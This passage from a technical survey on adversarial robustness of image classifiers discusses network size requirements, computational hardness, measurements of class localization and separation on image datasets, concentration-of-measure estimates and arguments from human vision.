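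No small network can do the same. There are $2^M$ labellings of $M$ points, and a given classifier agrees with at most about $2^{0.47M}$ of them on 90% or more of the points. Networks of one design with $P$ 32-bit parameters can represent at most $2^{32P}$ classifiers, so for most labellings $P$ must be at least about $M/60$, which here is more than $10^{509}$. The same argument works with more than two labels. These classes are finite sets of well-separated points, so they satisfy strong localization with $\delta=\gamma=0$.

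von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, derive a size requirement from different assumptions. They measure robustness by the average margin $m(f)$, the average distance from a data point to the nearest input with a different prediction. Their main theorem is for two classes, and they extend it to more by comparing each class with all the others. It assumes:

- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry with constant $\kappa$: if a function changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, it differs from its mean by $t$ or more with probability at most $2e^{-nt^2/(2\kappa)}$. The uniform distribution on the unit sphere has $\kappa$ of about 1.
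- The family of classifiers is finite. Its size has logarithm $P\ge N$, which plays the part of the number of parameters.
- Every classifier in the family has an ordinary risk of at least some $\tau>0$ on the whole distribution.

Under these and some technical conditions, with high probability every classifier whose training error is at least $\tau$ below the family's lowest risk has

$$m(f)<\max\left\{\frac{3C}\tau\sqrt{\frac{\kappa P}{nN}},\ \sqrt{\frac{8\kappa}n\log\frac{6C}\tau}\right\},$$

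where $C$ is an unspecified constant. To fit the training data this closely and keep an average margin that does not shrink with the dimension, $P$ must be of order $nN$. For the 60,000 training images of MNIST, $nN$ is 47 million. A second theorem covers infinite families of networks with continuous scores, and gives the same requirement up to logarithmic factors. It replaces the average margin with the average size of the score divided by the fastest rate at which the score can change.

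This result says little about separated classes. If the family contains a perfect classifier, the third assumption fails. Isoperimetry is also the property behind the impossibility theorems. The signed distance to the decision boundary changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, so it stays close to its mean for almost all inputs. If each label covers at least a fraction $q$ of the data, it follows that

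$$m(f)\le\sqrt{\frac\kappa n}\Bigl(\sqrt{2\ln(2/q)}+2.6\Bigr).$$

For $q=1/2$, $\kappa=1$ and $n=784$, the average margin is at most 0.15 for a network of any size. An average margin that stays constant as $n$ grows requires one label to cover all but an exponentially small part of the data. A large network with such a margin, which the theorem allows, would therefore have to memorize the training data in tiny regions and give almost every new input the same label. Von Berg and colleagues note that the theorem extends to mixtures of isoperimetric distributions. That version could describe classes that are each spread out but far apart, though it would still assume positive risk.

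They also trained fully connected networks with four or eight hidden layers to at least 99% training accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the average margin rose with layer width and then levelled off. They measured margins by attacking the networks with increasingly large perturbations, which can overestimate the margin if the attack misses a smaller perturbation that changes the prediction. The average also includes the margins of wrong predictions, and these networks classified only about half of the test images correctly.

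### When no efficient algorithm finds the classifier

Even if a small robust network exists and the sample is large enough to identify it, finding it may take too long. In *Adversarial Examples from Computational Constraints*, Bubeck and colleagues (2019) proved that, for a broad set of tasks, if a robust classifier exists, relatively few examples are enough to find one, though possibly only in exponential time. They also proved a hardness result for a two-class task that a simple linear classifier solves when there is no adversary. A robust classifier exists for this task even at large budgets, but no efficient statistical-query algorithm can learn one even at small budgets. Statistical-query algorithms use the data only through approximate averages, as many standard training methods do.

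Cryptography gives a simpler example with any number of classes. Each input consists of 256 random bits and one extra number. A secret 128-bit key determines a pseudorandom function, which assigns one of $K$ labels to each string of bits. Without the key, no efficient algorithm can distinguish the function's values from random ones. The extra number encodes the same label in steps smaller than the budget $\varepsilon$, which is below 1/2 in Euclidean distance.

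1. Without an adversary, the further number reveals the label, so learning is easy.
2. A robust classifier exists. It rounds the first 256 coordinates, which undoes any allowed change to them, and then applies the function with the secret key. A network of moderate size can do this.
3. About 10,000 examples are enough in principle. With 99% probability, every key that agrees with all of them has a robust risk below 1%.
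4. Finding such a key by trial means searching through up to $2^{128}$ candidates. An efficient learner cannot do much better than guess the label of a new string once the adversary has erased the further number, so its robust risk is about $1-1/K$.

This example depends on the unproven but widely held assumption that pseudorandom functions exist. The theorem for statistical-query algorithms does not need that assumption, but it does not cover algorithms that use individual examples directly. Both tasks are artificial, and neither result implies that the robust features of natural images are similarly hidden.

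## Whether image datasets meet the conditions

Nobody knows the class-conditional distributions of photographs, so researchers have to estimate localization and separation from samples.

### The volume of an image class

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured localization on three datasets in 2026. VegSeed has 4,500 photographs of vegetable seeds in 15 classes, and Food-30 has 15,000 photographs of 30 dishes. ResynthDB has 17,411 computer-generated pictures, classified by which of ten image generators made them. The researchers shrank every picture to several sizes, which changes the number of dimensions but keeps the content the same. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 dimensions, and one of 96 by 96 has 27,648.

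For each class, they calculated the principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the images vary along them. They then took the smallest box with sides along these directions that contains every sample. If the box has volume $V$ in $n$ dimensions, its exponent per dimension is

$$\lambda_c=-\frac{\ln V}{n}.$$

In the earlier notation, the sample is localized with $\lambda=n\lambda_c$ and $C=1$. The geometric mean of the box's side lengths is $e^{-\lambda_c}$, which is about 0.45 for $\lambda_c=0.80$ and about 0.05 for $\lambda_c=2.91$.

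| Dataset | Box around | 32×32 | 48×48 | 64×64 | 96×96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | one class (average) | 0.80 | 1.34 | 1.82 | 2.91 |
| VegSeed | whole dataset | 0.43 | 0.90 | 1.35 | 2.31 |
| Food-30 | one class (average) | 0.82 | 1.17 | 1.53 | 2.27 |
| Food-30 | whole dataset | 0.65 | 0.96 | 1.26 | 1.86 |
| ResynthDB | one class (average) | 1.28 | 1.66 | 2.02 | 2.70 |
| ResynthDB | whole dataset | 1.17 | 1.53 | 1.87 | 2.46 |

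The exponent is positive for every class and rises with resolution, so the volume of the boxes shrinks faster than exponentially as the number of dimensions grows. An average VegSeed class at 32 by 32 pixels fits in a box of volume $e^{-2458}$, which is far smaller than it needs to be for a robust classifier. For a Euclidean budget of 0.5 in 3,072 dimensions, the Brunn–Minkowski argument for the cube gives a factor of only about $e^{-117}$.

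At the measured exponents, the impossibility theorem for the cube also gives no information about these classes unless the images are changed a great deal. With $\lambda_c=0.80$, the mean squared change per pixel value must exceed about $\lambda_c/\pi=0.25$, which is enough to turn any image into uniform grey.

Most of the localization is common to the whole dataset. At 96 by 96 pixels, the whole-dataset exponent is 79% of the class average for VegSeed, 82% for Food-30 and 91% for ResynthDB. Pictures of any kind fill a tiny part of the cube because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values. This localization doesn't help distinguish one class from another.

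The remaining difference may also be due to the number of original photographs rather than the classes. A VegSeed class has 300 originals, while the box for the whole dataset uses nearly all 4,500. A smaller set of originals varies less, whatever its labels. The difference at 96 by 96 pixels is largest for VegSeed (0.60), smaller for Food-30 (0.41), which has 500 originals per class, and smallest for ResynthDB (0.24), where most classes have about 1,100. Boxes around 300 photographs chosen at random from all the VegSeed classes would show how much of the difference comes from the number of originals.

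### What else raises the exponent

A box has zero volume unless the sample has more images than dimensions. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues therefore flipped, rotated, cropped, filtered and compressed each original to make 36 to 100 altered copies, so that each class had at least 30,000 images. They describe this as a numerical device and do not claim that the copies follow the true class distribution. For VegSeed at 96 by 96 pixels, 300 originals can span at most 300 of the 27,648 dimensions, so the copies determine the box's size in nearly all the others.

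The sample size also stays near 30,000 while the number of dimensions grows. When the two are close, the samples vary little in some directions by chance, and some principal components lie along those directions. For a Gaussian class and 30,000 independent samples, this raises the exponent by about 0.03 at 32 by 32 pixels and 0.39 at 96 by 96. The altered copies are not independent, so the effect on the real data could be larger.

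A box that contains every image in a sample may not contain the whole class. If the directions were fixed in advance and the images varied independently along each one, a box fitted to 30,000 images would contain a new image with probability 81% at 32 by 32 pixels, but only 16% at 96 by 96. Choosing the directions from the same sample lowers these probabilities further. The published analysis sets the missing mass (the share of the class outside the box) to zero, which is correct only for the sample.

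These errors probably don't overturn the finding that the classes are localized, because doubling every side of a box would lower its exponent by only 0.69. The boxes can also be too large, because they can extend outside the cube. If every pixel value were independent and uniform between 0 and 1, a box fitted in the same way would do so, and its exponent would be about −0.8 at 32 by 32 pixels.

The rise with resolution is harder to interpret, because the exponent can rise without making robust classification any easier. Suppose we enlarge a class of 32 by 32 images with exponent 0.80 by turning each pixel into a 3 by 3 block, and add weak noise that gives the box a side of 0.01 in each new direction. The exponent rises to about 4.1, but by the earlier argument about enlarged MNIST images, the lowest achievable robust risk hardly changes if the budget grows in proportion to the distances.

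The exponent also depends on the units. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues scale pixel values to lie between 0 and 1, a natural choice because it gives the input space volume 1. With values from 0 to 255, every exponent would fall by $\ln255=5.5$ and become negative, so an exponent can be interpreted only if the scale is known.

Finally, the boxes do not test separation. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider strong localization generally intractable to check for real images, and use attacks on trained networks instead.

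### Attacks at higher resolution

They trained 192 networks: four architectures, each with four kinds of training or defence, at four resolutions on three datasets. The defences were adversarial training, compressing the input as a JPEG and removing noise from it. For each image a network classified correctly, they looked for the smallest perturbation that would make the network misclassify it. They then recorded, for each network, the mean squared change per pixel value that was enough for 90% of these images. The table gives this number for the most robust network in each setting, followed by the corresponding Euclidean distance.

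| Dataset | 64×64 | 128×128 | 256×256 | 400×400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 0.00067 (2.9) | 0.00010 (2.2) | 0.000074 (3.8) | 0.000043 (4.6) |
| Food-30 | 0.00032 (2.0) | 0.00015 (2.7) | 0.000087 (4.1) | 0.000057 (5.2) |
| ResynthDB | 0.000071 (0.9) | 0.000038 (1.4) | 0.0000065 (1.1) | 0.0000031 (1.2) |

Attacks became 6 to 23 times easier between the lowest and highest resolutions when measured by mean squared change, but somewhat harder when measured by Euclidean distance. Mean squared change is the fairer measure for comparing the same picture at different sizes, because enlarging an image adds pixels, which increases all Euclidean distances.

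Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the trend comes from high-dimensional geometry, from the structure of the data or from the networks. But, as with the enlarged MNIST images, a classifier for large images can first average them down to 64 by 64 pixels. Averaging never increases the mean squared change, so the least robust risk at a fixed mean squared change cannot rise with resolution, and the trend must come from the networks and their training. (The experiments used bilinear interpolation to shrink the images, which is not quite the same as averaging.)

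The settings for adversarial training may have contributed to the trend. The training attack took at most 200 steps of size 0.01 at every resolution. If each step had Euclidean length 0.01, as is usual for this attack, it changed each training image by a Euclidean distance of at most 2. That limits the mean squared change to 0.00033 at 64 by 64 pixels and 0.000008 at 400 by 400. The settings cannot fully explain the trend, because networks without adversarial training also followed it.

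The networks for larger images were usually more accurate on unperturbed images, so they could have lower robust risk than the networks for smaller images when the perturbations were very small.

Forcing a particular wrong label took a larger change to the image than the theory for high dimensions might suggest. Averaged over the target labels, the mean squared change was 2.2 to 3.9 times that of an untargeted attack, or about 1.5 to 2 times the distance. The ratio fell as resolution increased on VegSeed and Food-30, but on ResynthDB it was higher at 400 by 400 pixels than at 64 by 64.

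### Distances between classes

Yang and colleagues tested separation directly in 2020. For each training and test image, they found the training image with a different label that was closest in $\ell_\infty$ distance. The datasets included Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of ImageNet's photographs into nine broad classes.

| Dataset | Usual budget $\varepsilon$ | $2\varepsilon$ | Smallest distance between training images | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image |
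|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

All the distances are larger than $2\varepsilon$, so a classifier with zero robust risk exists for each of these samples. This is consistent with the lower bounds from linear programs and optimal transport, which are zero or nearly zero at such values of $\varepsilon$.

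The table leaves out a few images. SVHN has one picture that appears twice, labelled 1 and 5, and a pair of very similar pictures, one of them mislabelled. Removing three of the 73,257 training images fixes both cases. Restricted ImageNet has three pictures that each appear twice, once labelled as a cat and once as a dog, and two other noisy examples. No classifier can be right about both copies of a picture with two different labels, even without an adversary, but these cases add only a few thousandths of a percentage point to the lowest achievable robust risk.

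Yang and colleagues trained networks with access to the test images to show that ordinary networks can represent robust classifiers for these samples. Robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set reached 99.99% at a budget of 0.031. A comparable network with normal adversarial training reached about 93% on its training images and 44% on the test images. So the network was large enough to separate the images robustly, but much of the robustness it learned in training did not carry over to new images.

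### Separation in a sample and in the population

Yang and colleagues also gave every image a random label and measured the distances again. On CIFAR-10, the smallest distance between differently labelled training images was 0.125, which is still twice $2\varepsilon$. So some classifier makes no errors on the randomly labelled sample, even under attack. But no classifier can predict random labels on new images better than chance, so with ten equally likely labels the lowest possible population risk is 0.9, with or without an adversary.

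The closest training image with a different label was on average 0.479 away with the true CIFAR-10 labels and 0.476 away with random ones. At this scale, $\ell_\infty$ distance between pixels is almost unrelated to whether two photographs show the same kind of object. On MNIST the difference was larger, with averages of 0.990 for the true labels and 0.902 for random ones.

A sample can miss conflicts because each image may conflict with only a few of the many possible images. Suppose two equally common classes each consist of $10^{12}$ equally likely images, and each image has exactly one twin in the other class, less than $2\varepsilon$ away. All the mass can be paired, so $R^*=1/2$. If we draw 5,000 images from each class, the expected number of twin pairs is only 0.000025. The classes will almost certainly look perfectly separated, both within the sample and when we compare a new set of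 test images with it. We would need about a million images from each class to expect one twin pair.

Yang and colleagues argue that images close to another class must nevertheless be rare, because none turned up in the test sets. This is reasonable evidence about how often a new image will lie close to the existing training images, but much weaker evidence about $R^*$, which depends on all the images that could occur.

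Separation doesn't reveal the right label for a new image either. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) points out that an image can be closer to some image of another class than to any other image of its own class, even in a separated dataset, and calls this misalignment. If the CIFAR-10 classes were 0.212 apart, the earlier guarantee for the nearest-training-point rule would require a training image of the right class within 0.15 at the usual budget. The random-label experiment shows that the closest of about 45,000 training images is typically more than 0.4 away, so the guarantee would rarely apply.

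An overall measure of the distance between classes can also fail to predict how robust trained networks will be. *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019) compared altered versions of MNIST and found that greater distances between classes generally went with higher robust accuracy. But networks trained on a smoothed version were less robust than those trained on the original images or on a version whose pixels took only two values, even when the distances between classes were the same.

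### Estimates from concentration of measure

An older line of work tested whether concentration of measure could explain the vulnerability of networks. It used the error-region definition, so a classifier that errs on a set $E$ has adversarial risk equal to the mass of the expansion $E^{+\varepsilon}$. Among all classifiers with an ordinary error of at least $a$, the lowest adversarial risk is therefore

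$$h(a,\varepsilon)=\inf\{\,q(E^{+\varepsilon}) : q(E)\ge a\,\},$$

where $q$ is the distribution of all inputs. The quantity $1-h(a,\varepsilon)$ is known as intrinsic robustness.

*Empirically Measuring Concentration* (Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) estimates $h$ by searching for sets that grow slowly. For $\ell_\infty$, its algorithm finds the images with many close neighbours, groups them into clusters and covers each cluster with a box. Everything outside the boxes is the candidate for $E$. For $\ell_2$, the algorithm builds $E$ from balls centred on training images, adding one ball at a time.

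*Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (Prescott, Zhang and Evans, 2021) uses half-spaces instead. A half-space is all the images on one side of a flat boundary. Its expansion is another half-space, so the expansion's mass is easy to calculate. The algorithm tries boundaries based on the principal components. On a Gaussian test problem with a known answer of 84.13%, it found a half-space whose expansion held 84.18% of the samples. The earlier method found only sets whose expansions held 100%.

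The table gives the test mass of the best set for each method, before and after expansion:

| Dataset | $\ell_\infty$ budget | Boxes (2019) | Half-spaces (2021) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 1.15% → 7.24% | 1.25% → 1.75% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.3 | 6.13% → 17.46% | 5.24% → 8.01% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 5.94% → 18.13% | 5.22% → 6.28% |
| SVHN | 0.01 | 8.83% → 10.17% | 5.23% → 5.56% |

Any set found in this way gives an upper bound on $h$, apart from sampling error. The half-space results show that the 2019 paper's values were much too high to be lower bounds on the risk of existing classifiers, although the paper treats them as estimates of such bounds. Mahloujifar and colleagues compared an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of the time with a set whose share of the images was about equal to the network's ordinary error rate. The set's expansion contained 29% of the images, while attacks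 on the network succeeded on 53%. On MNIST the two figures were much closer, at 8.3% and 10.7%.

Concentration of measure therefore doesn't force an imperfect classifier of these images to be very vulnerable. But the result doesn't show whether the classes are separated, because $h$ does not depend on the labels. For example, CIFAR-10 with random labels has the same $h$ as the original.

Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, made the same criticism. They showed that for two Gaussian classes, the set that grows least is a half-space far from the boundary between the classes, where no sensible classifier would make its errors. They therefore searched only for sets of images that people find ambiguous. Their data came from CIFAR-10H, which records the labels that many people gave to each CIFAR-10 test image. If a fraction $\eta_y$ of people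 choose label $y$ and the official label is $c$, the label uncertainty of the image is

$$1-\eta_c+\max_{y\ne c}\eta_y.$$

An image's score is 0 if everyone agrees with the official label, 1 if another label is equally popular, and 2 if everyone agrees on a different one. More than 80% of the images scored below 0.1. The average was below 0.1 for all images, but between 0.17 and 0.23 for those that the most robust networks of the time misclassified.

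Requiring errors to have an average uncertainty of at least 0.17 lowered the estimate of intrinsic robustness on CIFAR-10 from 90% to 82%, at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 and an ordinary error of 8%. The best network in 2021 had a robust accuracy of 66%. The 82% estimate assumes both the 8% error and the ambiguity of the errors, so it is not a limit for every classifier. A better search might also find a set of errors that grows more slowly, which would raise the estimate.

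Ambiguous images explain only a small part of the networks' errors. When Zhang and Evans let one network abstain on the 2% of images with the highest uncertainty, its robust accuracy on the rest was 60.4%, compared with 59.5% on all images.

### The argument from human vision

People usually recognize a photograph after a small perturbation, and many authors take this as evidence that robust classifiers exist. This inference is sound if it is based on a person's robust risk, because a person who labels images is a randomized classifier and $R^*$ cannot be higher than that risk. If people were robust on nearly all images of every class, the converse theorem would also give sets, each containing most of one class, that are more than $2\varepsilon$ apart.

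A person's robust risk is hard to measure. Showing people images that were altered to fool a network tests only one perturbation per image, and that perturbation was chosen for the network. An experimenter can't calculate the worst perturbation for a person as one can for a network. A low error rate in such a test is therefore only a lower bound on the person's robust risk.

A better argument compares pairs of photographs. At an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, a photograph of a cat and one of a dog can be perturbed into the same image only if they differ by at most 16/255, or about 6% of the brightness range, at every pixel. Two ordinary photographs that similar would look almost the same, so it is hard to see how one could clearly show a cat and the other a dog. This reasoning covers all possible photographs, including near-identical pairs that a sample would miss, and it doesn't require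 finding the worst perturbation.

There are exceptions, since two nearly black pictures, one of a faint cat and one of a faint dog, could both be within 8/255 of the same uniform grey. Such pictures are rare in ordinary datasets. Images that people already find ambiguous are more common, and a small change to one of those could well alter the answer. In CIFAR-10H, about 2% of the images have an uncertainty above 0.7. (The paper also reports about 400 images above 1.2, which is inconsistent because 2% of the 10,000 images is only 200.) If conflicts are mostly limited to images like these, the lowest possible robust risk for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is probably a few percent, far below the 34% of the best network in 2021. This estimate is a rough judgement.

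The argument is better evidence that the classes are separated than that they have any particular volume, because robustness to a few changed pixels implies almost nothing about a class's volume, as shown earlier. The argument also doesn't show that a network could learn the classifier from 50,000 labelled images, since people draw on a lifetime of other visual experience.

The strength of the evidence from human vision also depends on the task and the budget. For the 400 by 400 pixel VegSeed images, a Euclidean budget of 4.6 can turn about seven pixels from black to white, which should not stop a person from recognizing a seed. In ResynthDB, the generators all received the same 100 prompts, so a picture's subject gives little indication of which generator made it. If people can't name the generator even for unaltered pictures, their vision provides no evidence that the ten classes are separated.
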